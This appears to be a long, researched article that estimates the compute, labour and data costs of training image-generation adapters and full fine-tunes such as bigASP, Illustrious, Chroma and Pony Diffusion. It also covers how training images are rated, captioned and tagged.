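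They evaluated each domain at two points in training. The shorter runs took 8 to 14 GPU-hours and the longer ones 12 to 21. For three of the domains, they also trained adapters on Animagine XL 3.1, a model based on SDXL. The shorter runs on that model took 1.5 to 2 hours and the longer ones 2.5 to 3. Those runs used two pictures per step and different settings, so the gap doesn't reflect the change of base model alone.

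Xiong and Yuan propose using a detection program to cut each picture into the whole subject, its parts and its details, then processing these related crops together during training. Preparation took 15 to 30 minutes of computing per dataset. In rankings by 20 people and by a language model, the shorter runs with this method beat ordinary training that lasted 50% longer. Half an hour of preparation could save several hours of training on the graphics card, although someone still had to collect the pictures.

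### What hosted trainers charge

A hosted trainer runs the job on its own GPUs. The user uploads a compressed folder of images and downloads the finished adapter. Civitai charges in Buzz, its site currency. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) gives the exchange rate as 1,000 Buzz per US dollar. Memberships still included Buzz at that rate in November 2026, according to Toolradar's *Civitai Pricing 2026* (2026).

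The prices below are for Civitai's default run of 2,000 steps with ten saved versions. They come from Civitai's *SDXL & SD1 LoRA training*, *Flux 1 LoRA training*, *Flux 2 Klein LoRA training* and *Chroma / ERNIE / Qwen / Z-Image LoRA training*.

| Base model | Price | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | $0.50 | 5–15 minutes |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 4 billion weights | $0.50 | 3–10 minutes |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 9 billion weights | $1.00 | 10–30 minutes |
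| Z-Image | $1.00 | 2–8 minutes |
| FLUX.1 | $2.00 | 10–30 minutes |
| Qwen-Image | $2.00 | 10–30 minutes |

For FLUX.1, Civitai charges 0.9 Buzz per step plus 20 Buzz for each saved version. A run of 2,000 steps with 10 saved versions therefore costs 2,000 × 0.9 + 10 × 20 = 2,000 Buzz. Shorter runs save little because Civitai charges at least 80% of the default price, so a run of 1,000 steps still costs $1.60.

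Sample pictures cost extra, about 8 Buzz each on the smaller Klein model. Making one for each of three prompts on each of ten versions adds about 240 Buzz, nearly half the price of the training.

Prices differ widely between sellers. muapi charges $4.00 per 1,000 steps for style adapters on the larger Klein model, which makes 2,000 steps eight times as expensive as on Civitai. It charges $2.00 per 1,000 steps for Qwen-Image, twice Civitai's price, and a flat $3.20 per run for FLUX.1. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, estimates that training a Klein adapter takes 15 to 45 minutes in its own example, and that the whole workflow takes 30 to 60 minutes. The companies' prices are firm evidence of what a customer pays, but their typical times are less reliable because they all sell the service they describe.

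Training can be free. Civitai gives users "blue" Buzz for activity on the site, and according to its *Submitting Work*, users can spend it on anything without adult content. *A guide to earning your 200+ daily (blue) buzz* describes how to collect about 200 a day, enough to train an SDXL adapter every three days. Google Colab also offers a free T4 card, though Hugging Face warns that a four-hour run may reach the usage limit.

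Users can also pay someone else to do the whole job. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 requests on Civitai in which users offered Buzz for a model or picture. Most of the requests were for LoRA adapters. About 84% of all the requests had ended with an award.

### Three budgets

The following budgets are for training the red-haired girl on FLUX.1 at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, with four failed runs before a good one. At Hugging Face's speed on the RTX 4090, processing 2,000 pictures of 512 × 768 pixels takes 29 minutes. The larger pictures have 2.7 times as many pixels, so they would take about 80 minutes if time rose in proportion. The work in the attention layers grows faster than the number of pixels, so the budgets allow 90 minutes per run, or 7.5 hours for all five.

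- *Own card.* A computer that draws 600 watts uses 4.5 kilowatt-hours, or $0.90 at an assumed $0.20 each.
- *Rented card.* Setting up and looking at samples also takes rented time, so the budget allows 10 hours. At an assumed $0.50 an hour for a 24 GB card, that is $5.
- *Hosted trainer.* Five runs on Civitai cost $10. Thirty sample pictures per run add about $2.40 if they cost the same as on the larger Klein model.

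Preparing the pictures takes 160 minutes and is done once. Each run adds 40 minutes for setting up and comparing versions, and publishing takes 20 minutes. With five runs, the total is 6 hours and 20 minutes. The table lists this time at $15 an hour.

| | Own card | Rented card | Hosted trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $0.90 | $5.00 | $12.40 |
| Labour | $95.00 | $95.00 | $95.00 |
| Total | $95.90 | $100.00 | $107.40 |

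Labour makes up at least 88% of every total. Doubling the rental rate would add only $5 to the middle budget. Many hobbyists would not count their evenings as a cost, so only the first line matters to them. *How to Train a Style Lora for Dummies*, a guide by a Civitai user, warns that its method costs about 2,000 Buzz, or $2.

The first column excludes the price of the card and the time needed to install the software. A $1,000 card would become cheaper than renting only after its owner had trained about 240 adapters. Buying a card just to train adapters makes little sense, but many people already own one for games.

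With larger datasets, labour makes up an even larger share of the cost. At the same pace, choosing, cropping and captioning 300 pictures would take 32 hours, worth $480. Xiong and Yuan's longest run took 21 hours on a 96 GB card, which would cost $42 at an assumed $2 an hour.

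## What published full fine-tunes cost

Training an adapter usually costs a few dollars in computing. Large full fine-tunes cost thousands, and Chroma, the largest with a known GPU count, would cost roughly $300,000 at ordinary rental prices. Few developers publish enough detail to check these costs. The best records come from fpgaminer, the hobbyist behind bigASP, who has written up three versions in detail and is open about mistakes.

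### bigASP v2 as a yardstick

bigASP is a series of fine-tunes for photorealistic pictures, including pornographic ones. For version 2, which *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL for 40M samples* describes, fpgaminer trained SDXL on 6.7 million images using a rented machine with eight H100s. It processed 80 images a second, so 40 million samples took 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. That comes to 1,111 GPU-hours. The bill was about $3,600, which works out at $3.24 per GPU-hour, close to the $3 that fpgaminer usually paid for an H100. Because these numbers agree with one another, the $3.24 rate is a reasonable one for pricing other runs.

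Version 2 could produce very good photographs, but it also produced a lot of mangled bodies. One of fpgaminer's theories was that the model hadn't trained for long enough, since Pony Diffusion XL, a popular SDXL fine-tune that had trained for much longer, rarely had the problem.

### Two months on a cheaper host

fpgaminer planned version 2.5, from 2025, as an easy side project that would reuse the old code, double the dataset to 13 million images and train on 150 million samples. *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL and Wasting $16k* gives the original plan as 22 days on eight H100s, for about $10,000.

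Then fpgaminer found a host that rented H100s for $1 an hour, which would have cut the bill to about $3,300. But its machines had only 1.5 TB of storage and the dataset took up 3 TB, so the training program would have to download pictures from online storage while it ran.

An existing library for loading training images could handle different image shapes only by splitting the images into more than 100 streams, and training on several GPUs then kept timing out. After about a week of debugging, fpgaminer spent two or three weeks writing a replacement. It first stored images in bundles of 32, as the original library did. But training uses images in random order, so the program had to download about 32 times as much data as it used. Storing each image separately fixed that, but every training step then needed 2,048 downloads, and the network couldn't deliver them fast enough to keep the GPUs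 busy.

fpgaminer gave up on the host after two months. If that was full-time work, about 350 hours, then success would have saved about $19 for every hour spent. It would have been a poor bargain for a professional engineer even if it had worked.

### Three failed runs and a bill that doesn't add up

A single machine would still have needed 22 days, so fpgaminer rented four from another company, Nebius, with 32 H100s in total, at $120 an hour. The training loss spiked three times, ruining the run each time. For the next attempt, fpgaminer doubled the batch size to 4,096 and froze both text encoders, where the problem seemed to start. That run finished in about six days. fpgaminer estimates the total cost at $16,000, including $6,000 wasted.

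The cluster processed 300 samples a second, which is enough to recompute the cost of the successful run:

150,000,000 ÷ 300 = 500,000 seconds = 138.9 hours

138.9 hours × $120 = $16,667

So the last run alone should have cost more than the reported total of $16,000. Subtracting $6,000 from that total leaves $10,000 for the run, or $72 an hour for the cluster instead of $120. The original plan has a similar gap, since it budgeted $10,000, but 22 days on eight H100s at $3 an hour each comes to $12,700. Perhaps fpgaminer added $6,000 to the planned $10,000, in which case the real total at $120 an hour would be nearer $22,700.

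The GPU-hour figures are more reliable than the dollar figures. The successful run used 4,444 GPU-hours and cost between $10,000 and $16,700. At version 2's rate, it would have cost $14,400.

fpgaminer rented 32 cards to save time, and memory had little to do with it. Each card used about 31 GB at peak, well under half of what an H100 has. Splitting the work made each card somewhat slower: it processed nearly 11 samples a second alone, 9.6 in a group of eight and 9.4 in the full cluster. One H100 working alone would have needed about 158 days.

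### What the extra training bought

According to the *bigASP V2.5* model card, about one picture in eight came out decent, compared with one in 40 for version 2. These figures are the developer's impressions, not the results of a formal test. Very dark and very bright scenes also improved. Anime-style drawings stayed terrible, although much of the new data was anime.

In *bigASP 3.0 Progress Update (and 2.6)*, fpgaminer partly blames the descriptions of those drawings. The training program left out tags at random, so a tag with 5,000 examples might appear in only 2,500 prompts, and the model failed to learn concepts that were already rare. Fixing this with more computing would have been expensive.

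It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from longer training, because version 2.5 had twice as many images, new captions, frozen text encoders and a different training objective as well. By 2026 fpgaminer no longer believed that longer training could fix mangled bodies. When the user bbbla asked in *Recurring bigasp flesh monstrosities* why they still appeared in version 3, fpgaminer answered that no amount of ordinary training would remove them from a model with such a broad range, and that the remedies were a narrow, carefully selected dataset or reinforcement learning on the model's own pictures.

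At Civitai's default price of 50 cents, the $16,000 that fpgaminer reported would pay for 32,000 SDXL adapters.

### Pricing Illustrious from its step counts

Illustrious is a series of anime fine-tunes of SDXL from the company OnomaAI, trained largely on pictures from Danbooru. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of training steps and the batch size for four versions. Multiplying the two gives the number of samples seen in training.

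| Version | Images | Steps × batch size | Samples seen | Picture size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1 | 7.5 million | 781,250 × 192 | 150 million | 1024 × 1024 |
| v1.0 | 10 million | 625,000 × 128 | 80 million | 1536 × 1536 |
| v1.1 | 12 million | 93,750 × 512 | 48 million | 1536 × 1536 |
| v2.0 | 20 million | 78,125 × 512 | 40 million | 1536 × 1536 |

The totals match the number of passes through the data that the paper reports for each version: 20, 8, 4 and 2.

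OnomaAI trained version 0.1 for as many samples as bigASP v2.5, from the same base model and at a similar picture size. At bigASP's speed and $3.24 per GPU-hour, this would have cost about $14,400. The true cost could differ by a fair amount, because OnomaAI also trained the text encoders and may have used other hardware. The three later versions used pictures with 2.25 times as many pixels. If training time rises in proportion, they needed about 11,200 GPU-hours in total, or $36,000. That would bring the whole series to about $50,000.

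Some fine-tunes are much smaller. Park, Koh and colleagues list Animagine XL 3.1, another anime model, at 91,030 training steps of 96 pictures each, or 8.7 million samples. That comes to about 260 GPU-hours and $840. Kohaku XL Delta, with 3.7 million samples, comes to about $350.

Step counts from secondhand tables can be misleading. Kohaku XL Zeta is listed with 16,548 steps of 128 images, or 2.1 million samples, but its dataset had 8.4 million images. Either the model was trained on only a quarter of its data, or the table leaves out gradient accumulation. The second explanation seems much more likely, because accumulating four batches per step would give 8.5 million samples, almost exactly one pass through the dataset. A cost calculated from the listed figures would then be too low by a factor of four.

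### OnomaAI's search for a newer base

SDXL's text encoders handle full sentences badly, so OnomaAI looked for a base model that would handle them better. *Illustrious-LU v0.03* describes the tests, which began in January 2025 with Infinity, an image model with eight billion parameters. The developer dropped Infinity because ten passes through eight million pictures would have taken months on a machine with eight H100s. Two months on such a machine would cost about $38,000 at $3.24 per GPU-hour.

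The second candidate, Lumina 2.0, is a diffusion transformer with two billion parameters that uses a language model as its text encoder. Before fine-tuning, it drew illustrations very badly and could not draw any of the famous anime characters. After training on 22 million samples, it could draw several popular characters recognisably, and a few with only about 2,500 pictures in the dataset, though less accurately. The developer counted this as 15% of the training that Illustrious v0.1 had received and expected to need at least eight times as much computing.

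Another post, *Illustrious XL 3.0-3.5-vpred*, puts the Lumina model about 20% of the way to v0.1's level after "several thousand dollars" of training, including trial and error. If that means $3,000 to $5,000 and the cost rises in proportion, reaching v0.1's level would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The newer and slightly smaller network did not make the job much cheaper, because most of the expense goes to showing the model enough pictures of enough characters, and Lumina had to learn them almost from scratch.

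### Chroma and its 105,000 GPU-hours

Chroma starts from FLUX.1-schnell, the fast version of FLUX.1. Its developer, lodestones, first made the network smaller. FLUX.1 uses 3.3 billion of its 12 billion parameters for layers that pass the current picture's noise level and a short summary of the prompt to the rest of the network. lodestones reports in *Chroma* that setting the summary to zero barely changed the output, which left 3.3 billion parameters to encode only the noise level, a single number between 0 and 1. Replacing them with 250 million parameters took one day on an RTX 3090 and shrank the model to 8.9 billion.

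The training that followed cost far more. lodestones selected five million pictures from a pool of 20 million, including anime, furry art, other artwork and photographs. One stated aim was to make the model "fully uncensored" and restore the anatomy missing from FLUX.1.

On an early version of the model page, the developer mentions more than 6,000 H100-hours and asks for donations to continue. The figure of 105,000 is the developer's own. It comes from lodestones' release announcement, which Diffus' *Chroma* (2025) reproduces, and has no breakdown by model or run. The page for the finished base model, lodestones' *Chroma1-Base*, describes the data and the changes to the network but gives no GPU-hours, though the developer promises a technical report later.

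VESSL AI, a cloud company, charged $19.12 an hour for eight H100s in 2026, or $2.39 per GPU. 105,000 GPU-hours would cost $251,000 at that price and $340,000 at bigASP v2's rate. A donor with a large contract or its own GPUs may have paid less.

Chroma's figure of 105,000 H100 hours is surprisingly high for a single run. At 512 × 512 pixels, FLUX.1's design processes 1,024 image tokens and up to 512 text tokens per sample. With two operations per weight per token and four passes per training step (including one to recompute activations), each sample takes about 109 trillion operations. In 105,000 hours, an H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would process 1.4 billion samples, or about 280 passes through Chroma's dataset. By comparison, Illustrious v0.1 made 20 passes and bigASP v2.5 fewer than 12 through their own datasets.

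Even at a fifth of that speed, Chroma would have made 55 passes. Its training may have been slow, but the total hours probably also cover other work, since lodestones writes that they went into "these models" and the release included a high-resolution version, a faster version and an unfinished one that works directly on pixels.

lodestones ran into sudden jumps in the loss as well, and traced them to the choice of noise levels. FLUX.1's recipe trains mostly on the middle levels, so the network seldom sees the extremes and makes large errors when it does. Training on the extremes more often prevented the jumps. bigASP v2.5 also concentrated on the middle levels, so its three failed runs could have had the same cause, although fpgaminer suspected the text encoders. If so, a change to one line of code might have saved $6,000.

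### Fine-tunes from 2026

For bigASP 3, fpgaminer first experimented with Wan2.2 5B, a video model with five billion parameters. The weights took 20 GB and the rest of the training state 60 GB, for a total of 80 GB, or the standard 16 bytes per weight. With activations added, full training did not fit on a 96 GB card. Renting bigger cards would have cost about $90 for each test of one million samples, so fpgaminer instead trained a rank-128 adapter on two H100s, which took 38 hours per test. Good settings for an adapter differ from those for a full fine-tune, so the tests could not determine the settings for the real run.

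fpgaminer then chose a different base. *In-development models for bigASP 3* offers unfinished checkpoints built on the nine-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein, without any information on cost.

lodestones moved on to the 12.9-billion-parameter Krea 2. The first version of the new model, Kroma, came out as a rank-256 adapter together with changes to some smaller layers. In August 2026 lodestones replaced it with a complete checkpoint. ComfyUI Wiki's *Kroma v0.2* (2026) describes the new version as further fine-tuning "without the LoRA delta compression", which suggests that the adapter had been a compressed copy of a full fine-tune all along. Later that month came a version trained on Krea 2's original weights instead of its fast variant. ComfyUI Wiki's *Kroma v0.3* (2026) gives the file size as 51.3 GB, or four bytes per weight. Users of an adapter would have downloaded a small fraction of that.

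Another 2026 project, Anima-2.9B, used much cheaper hardware. Enthusiasts extended Anima, an anime model with two billion parameters, to 2.9 billion using eight RTX 5080 gaming cards with 16 GB each. A full fine-tune of a model that size needs 46 GB by the standard calculation, which is too much for any one of these cards. That is less than 6 GB per card if divided evenly among the eight, before activations.

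Eight such cards cost about $8,000 at their launch price of $999. That is half of what fpgaminer reported spending on bigASP v2.5, and the owner keeps the cards. Running all eight at full power for a month uses about 2,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs $420 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Buying cards can make sense for someone who plans several long runs on a small model, but not for someone training only adapters.

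### The bills compared

Values in italics are calculated from bigASP's speed and a price of $3.24 per GPU-hour, unless the text above gives another basis. The other values come from the developers, except Animagine's dataset size, which comes from Park, Koh and colleagues, and Pony Diffusion's sample count, which fpgaminer estimated. Dashes mark missing values.

| Model | Base | Images | Samples seen | GPU-hours | Cost | Payer |
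|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animagine XL 3.1 | SDXL | 2.1 million | *8.7 million* | *260* | *$840* | – |
| bigASP v2 | SDXL | 6.7 million | 40 million | *1,111* | $3,600 | its developer |
| bigASP v2.5, final run | SDXL | 13 million | 150 million | *4,444* | *$10,000–16,700* | its developer |
| Illustrious v0.1 | SDXL | 7.5 million | *150 million* | *4,400* | *$14,400* | OnomaAI |
| Pony Diffusion V6 XL | SDXL | – | around 150 million | – | – | – |
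| Illustrious test on Lumina | Lumina 2.0 | – | 22 million | – | several thousand dollars | OnomaAI |
| Chroma | FLUX.1-schnell | 5 million | – | 105,000 | *$251,000–340,000* | anonymous donor, sponsor |
| Anima-2.9B | Anima | – | – | – | – | – |

The cost of the SDXL models depends almost entirely on the number of samples, which ranges from under nine million to 150 million. By comparison, Yandex's fine-tune of SDXL on its small curated dataset took 80 GPU-hours. Chroma cost far more than the others because its network is larger and lodestones apparently trained it for much longer.

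### Who paid

fpgaminer seems to have paid for bigASP personally. After version 2, fpgaminer wrote that a $3,600 run made it "tough for me to do much more", and then spent more than four times as much on the next one. The model card links to a donations page, but doesn't say how much it brings in. A dedicated hobbyist with a good income can afford this about once a year, in the way that other people pay for a boat.

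Very few individuals could afford to train Chroma. Its developer, lodestones, thanks an anonymous donor for funding the main training and data collection, and Fictional.ai, a company that offers the model on its platform. Users can read what the developer changed and why, but they can't find out who paid for most of the work or what that person wanted from it.

OnomaAI paid for Illustrious and the Lumina test. It says it also secretly supported someone who was trying to train FLUX.1 and reduce its size. It is fairly clear that this was Chroma's developer, because OnomaAI's developer writes of leaving FLUX.1 to "a talented researcher", with Chroma as the result. Neither post gives an amount or connects OnomaAI with the anonymous donor.

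Subscriptions can cover the cost too. NovelAI charges users for access to its own anime image generator, which Park, Koh and colleagues list as closed source. Subscribers can use the model but can't train it further. bigASP and Chroma have no subscription income because anyone can download them for free.

### Costs that stay out of the reports

Over a third of fpgaminer's reported spending went on failed runs. There is no reason to think other developers fail much less, but most of them publish only the run that worked, and a project that failed completely would probably leave no model page. OnomaAI mentions its abandoned Infinity test in a few sentences, without giving the cost. It also trained a version of Illustrious with a different objective, which lost earlier abilities and produced badly oversaturated colours because of an error in the noise schedule. Fixing the colours took another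 version, and OnomaAI's post gives no separate cost for either.

The reports also leave out wages. At the $15 an hour used earlier for adapters, two months of full-time work on streaming would add $5,250 to the cost of bigASP v2.5. Small test runs to try ten settings for bigASP 3 on rented cards would also have cost $900 before the main run began.

Developers may also have reasons to report a high number or a low one. lodestones was asking for donations, and a large GPU count shows supporters what their money pays for. A research team presenting an efficient method wants a small number, and can lower it by counting only the final run. I would treat the price of a single successful run as a project's minimum cost and add at least 50% for failures.

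### Training from scratch on a small budget

Training a new model used to cost far more than any fine-tune. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* cites Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque's figure of about 150,000 A100-hours for the original Stable Diffusion. Alibaba's *Z-Image* reports that its new model took 314,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Chroma, a fine-tune, took a third as many GPU-hours as Z-Image.

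Sehwag and colleagues (2025) got the cost down to $1,890 in *Stretching Each Dollar*. They trained a 1.16-billion-parameter transformer on 37 million real and synthetic images, which took 2.6 days on eight H100s. Much of the saving came from patch masking, which removes a random share of each image's patches during training so that the network has less to process. The finished model can still generate whole images.

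| Model | Parameters | GPU-hours | Cost | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | about 1 billion | 150,000 (A100) | $600,000 | *$4.00* |
| Z-Image | 6 billion | 314,000 (H800) | $630,000 | *$2.00* |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 1.16 billion | *499* (H100) | $1,890 | *$3.79* |

Sehwag and colleagues describe their model as 118 times cheaper than Stable Diffusion models. That implies Stable Diffusion cost about $223,000, far below Mostaque's figure of $600,000. If both figures refer to the same 150,000 hours, the lower one works out to about $1.50 per A100-hour and the higher one to $4. The GPU-hours in the table differ by a factor of 300, partly because an H100 is faster than an A100.

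Training a small image model from scratch can therefore cost about half as much as bigASP v2 did. However, Sehwag and colleagues' model generates 512 × 512 images, which have a quarter as many pixels as SDXL's usual output. They report a good FID score of 12.7 on a standard set of captioned photographs, but a good FID score is weak evidence that a model can draw a particular character or a convincing hand.

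fpgaminer considered a custom model for bigASP 3 and expected it to need more computing than a fine-tune, even with cheaper training methods. The programs that people use to generate pictures would also have needed changes to run it, and fpgaminer thought this impossible for the ones that nobody maintains any more. bigASP v2.5, by contrast, has the same architecture as every other SDXL model. To run it in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, users only had to add one existing component to their setup.

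## The work of selecting, rating and describing millions of images

A developer's GPU bill covers only the last stage of a full fine-tune. Before training, developers have to choose millions of images, rate their quality and attach text to each one. Ten million images are too many to rate by hand, so developers rate a few thousand, train a small model on those ratings and use it to rate the rest. For the text, they rely on captioning models and on tags that volunteers wrote for other purposes.

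Pony Diffusion is the best-documented case. Version 6 is a full fine-tune of SDXL that generates My Little Pony characters, furry art (animals with human features), cartoons and anime. Its developer, AstraliteHeart, who founded the company PurpleSmartAI, has published long accounts of the data work, including the mistakes.

### Rating 20,000 pictures

A model trained on both good and bad drawings will produce both. Training only on the good ones would leave it with too few examples of many minor characters. AstraliteHeart therefore kept pictures of varying quality and added a quality label to each caption, so that users could ask for better ones. The user guide *Pony Diffusion V6 XL Prompting Resources and Info* reproduces AstraliteHeart's January 2024 explanation of the method.

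Image boards let their users vote on pictures, and early versions of Pony used those scores. AstraliteHeart came to distrust the scores. People vote for the subject as much as for the drawing, so explicit pictures and favourite characters score higher than the drawing deserves. A picture's score also depends on its age, and scores from different sites don't match.

For V6, AstraliteHeart used the votes only to assemble a wide range of pictures, then personally rated about 20,000 of them from 1 to 5. The set had to include styles such as sketches, 3D renders and semi-realistic art, because the rating model would be inaccurate on any style that was missing. The work took weeks, which is plausible, since rating 20,000 pictures at 25 seconds each would take 139 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work.

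AstraliteHeart trained a small network on about 20,000 personal ratings to predict a picture's rating from the vector that CLIP produces for it. The network gave every new picture a score between 0 and 1. *Towards Pony Diffusion V7* reports that AstraliteHeart cut a pool of about 10 million pictures, roughly 500 for each personal rating, to 2.6 million for Pony Diffusion V6.

fpgaminer built the rating model for bigASP v2 differently. It is hard to say whether a picture deserves a 6 or a 7, but fairly easy to say which of two pictures is better. As *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL for 40M samples* explains, fpgaminer rated 2,000 images in head-to-head comparisons, while a vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures as input) suggested an answer and a reason. The machine's choices matched fpgaminer's 83% of the time. It was worst at noticing compression damage and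 blur.

A small network then learned to predict which picture in a pair would win, and was right for 90% of the test pairs. It made more than 64 million comparisons among 8,192 pictures to give each one an Elo rating, as in chess. fpgaminer divided these ratings into ten levels and trained a final network to assign a picture's level directly. This network chose the correct level 54% of the time, with near misses such as an 8 for a 7 counted as errors.

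### A label that worked only as a whole

Each training caption for Pony V5 began with one score tag. A user who typed score_8 got pictures of that level, but none better. For V6, AstraliteHeart lengthened the labels to let users request a certain level "and up".

| Picture's level | V5 label | V6 label |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (best) | score_9 | score_9, then five more tags from score_8_up down to score_4_up |
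| 8 | score_8 | score_8, then four more tags from score_7_up down to score_4_up |

Every picture at the top level had the same six tags in the same order. Training therefore did not push the network to learn what each tag meant by itself, and the network linked the whole string to good-looking pictures. AstraliteHeart compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The scheme also gave the tag score_8_up only to pictures at level 9, so the tag could not have come to mean "level 8 and up".

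AstraliteHeart noticed the problem well past the midpoint of a run that took two to three months on expensive hardware. Switching to shorter labels for the rest of the run had little effect, so V6 came out with the mistake. Its model card, *Pony_Diffusion_V6_XL*, recommends starting prompts with all six tags and warns that score_9 alone has a much weaker effect.

bigASP v2 copied the idea of score tags from Pony but presented them separately. A picture at level 3 could get score_3, score_3_up, score_2_up or score_1_up, and the training program usually picked one of these at random, occasionally two or three. One time in ten it added none, so the model would also work for people who never type a score tag.

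### Ten million pictures for V7

For V7, AstraliteHeart enlarged the pool to over 30 million pictures and set out to select about 10 million. *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow* gives the mixture as 25% anime, 25% realistic pictures, 20% Western cartoons, 10% pony, 10% furry and 10% everything else. The number of pony pictures rose, but their share fell because few good ones were left to add.

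The rating model had been trained on few realistic pictures, so AstraliteHeart added 10,000 human ratings to cover them. AstraliteHeart also tried to replace CLIP with newer networks, but some of these gave too much weight to details. After a few pictures with a certain pose had received similar ratings, they ranked other pictures with that pose far too high, and adding ratings to correct one such error led to another. Newer versions of CLIP did worse than the old one from OpenAI, which V7 kept.

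Captioning was a bigger job. Only about half of V6's pictures had captions, and the rest had only tags. V7 was to have a detailed caption for every picture, and AstraliteHeart tested four captioning models.

| Model | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | worked well with tags as hints, lightly censored | captions slightly too weak, no reply about a licence |
| Dolphin 72B | uncensored, followed instructions well | invented plausible details, slow |
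| InternVL2 40B | best captions, good at reading text, uncensored | too large for home computers |
| Florence-2 | very small and fast | could not use complex tag hints |

The team chose InternVL2 over other models to caption the images. They wrote and edited over a thousand sample captions to improve its output, partly to get rid of stock openings such as "The image depicts". A model with 40 billion weights takes up 80 GB at 2 bytes each, before it processes any images, so AstraliteHeart publicly appealed for a company or wealthy individual with access to servers that had at least 80 GB of VRAM. A copy of the V7 model card, *Pony V7*, credits the GPU rental company Runpod with providing the computing.

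AstraliteHeart had expected the captioning to need as much time and as many resources as the training, and it did take months. The final size of the dataset is uncertain, because the model card gives about 10 million pictures but the company's page, also titled *Pony V7*, gives about 8.5 million.

### How V7 turned out

The weights appeared in the company's *pony-v7-base* repository around late October 2025. V7 builds on AuraFlow, a newer open model, instead of SDXL. According to the model card, V7 is much better than V6 at backgrounds and scenes with several characters.

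Two early users had trouble getting attractive pictures from V7. In *Feedback after release*, CalamitousFelicitousness found the results uneven and very few of them pleasing. In the same thread, nicoboss called V7 "extremely hard to prompt" but got better pictures than with V6 after enough effort. Two people are a small sample, but the developer's account is consistent with theirs. In *Long path to V7 and beyond*, AstraliteHeart reports that score tags often fail to overcome the rest of the prompt, and that some ordinary words force a style, such as "portrait", which produces a photograph however firmly the prompt asks for a drawing.

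AstraliteHeart partly blames the captions, because each picture had only one and it was always long. The example in *Captioning and prompting primer for V7*, for a pony in a wedding dress, has 127 words of description followed by 32 tags. Adding short and medium versions would have multiplied captioning work that already took months. V7's text encoder, T5, also needs so much memory that the team had to encode the captions in advance, which left only a few fixed variants to choose from during training. The resulting model can draw one prompt well and a slightly different one badly. This fits the experiment by Brack and colleagues, in which a model trained only on long captions did badly on very short prompts.

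The captions can't fully explain the problem, though. Single words can also determine the style of Chroma's images, even though Chroma had different training data, and AstraliteHeart suspects that the move from CLIP to other text encoders caused this in both models. V7 may also have trained too briefly, because the team used full-size pictures throughout, and a 1,024-pixel picture takes about four times as long to process as a 512-pixel one. Without a version of V7 that differs only in its captions, we can only guess how much each cause contributed.

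V7 draws text worse than AuraFlow did before the fine-tune, because most of the pictures selected for training contained no writing.

For later versions, AstraliteHeart has switched to Google's Gemini, which can write several captions of different lengths for each picture and is "surprisingly relaxed" about the pictures' content. Pony's development depends on Fictional, PurpleSmartAI's app for chatting with invented characters. Fictional also sponsored Chroma, so PurpleSmartAI has supported two of the best-known open fine-tunes.

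### Tags from volunteers

V7's captions end with tags in the style of Danbooru, an anime image board whose users have been labelling pictures since 2005. *Danbooru2021*, a copy of the board made for machine learning, contains 4.9 million images with 162 million tags, an average of 33 per image. The 2017 edition had 2.9 million images with an average of 26 tags each. Nyanko Devs' *Danbooru2026* has over 11 million images.

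The tags cover the franchise, the characters, the artist, the contents of the picture and properties of the file. Some take expertise to apply. One marks badly drawn feet, because artists often draw two left feet by accident, and another marks jokes that depend on knowing that two characters share a voice actor.

If a volunteer needs three seconds per tag, 162 million tags take 135,000 hours, which would cost about $2 million at $15 an hour. This estimate is rough because some tags add others automatically, while corrections and discussions take extra time. Neither dataset's page gives the number of contributors.

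Other boards do the same for other subjects, such as e621 for furry art and Derpibooru for My Little Pony. Several of AstraliteHeart's sample captions for V7 describe pictures from Derpibooru. In their paper on Illustrious, Park and colleagues list ten anime fine-tunes of SDXL, counting versions separately. All ten use tag-based prompts. Eight started from the pictures' original tags, and the two latest versions of Illustrious combined tags with captions written in sentences.

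Danbooru's operators have always supported other uses of their data. They offer an export of the whole database and gave permission for *Danbooru2021*. But they can give permission only on behalf of the site. The pictures are uploaded by users, who often aren't the artists, and Nyanko Devs state that the original images keep their copyrights.

Many artists object to AI programs using their work. Nieman Lab reported that the phrase "No AI Learning" spread among Japanese Twitter users after the launch of Mimic, a service people soon used to copy other artists' work. Its developer suspended it within hours. NovelAI's image generator, which Park and colleagues list as trained on Danbooru, drew a similar reaction. Fur Affinity, a gallery site for furry art, banned AI-generated pictures on the grounds that the programs sample other artists' work, according to Flayrah's *Fur Affinity bans artworks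 generated by artificial intelligence programs*.

Danbooru, whose tags made anime generators possible, also rejects AI-generated pictures and accepts AI-assisted ones only with "high-quality human retouching", according to Fanlore's *AI Generated Content*. Whatever the reason for the rule, it keeps most generated pictures out of future training sets.

### What automatic taggers copy

Trainers whose pictures come from outside Danbooru can use an automatic tagger, an image classifier trained on the site's pictures and tags. It assigns a probability to each tag in its vocabulary and keeps the tags above a threshold. This removes the need to type tags by hand, but the tagger can only use tags that Danbooru's volunteers chose to record.

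*danbooru-tagger-v1*, from 2026, has a vocabulary of 24,000 tags. Its developer trained it on 677,355 posts newer than the training data of earlier public taggers. In the developer's own tests, its macro-F1 score rose from 0.438 to 0.569 when training could change the whole image encoder instead of only the last layer. This score, which would be 1 for a perfect tagger, penalises both missing and wrong tags and gives rare tags as much weight as common ones. Some of the shortfall comes from tags that volunteers left out when labelling the pictures, because a tagger that correctly adds them is marked wrong.

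Park and colleagues ran into several such gaps with Illustrious. Many pictures, even some with several characters, have very few tags. The tag "doctor" can mean a profession or a particular character, and the first version of the model handled the prompt "1boy, doctor" badly. It could draw a sword or stained glass but struggled with "covering wound with left hand", because the tags include too few examples of such a specific action. Female characters also far outnumber male ones on the board, so a model trained on it may draw men less well. The team removed some unfocused tags and added generated pictures to correct this.

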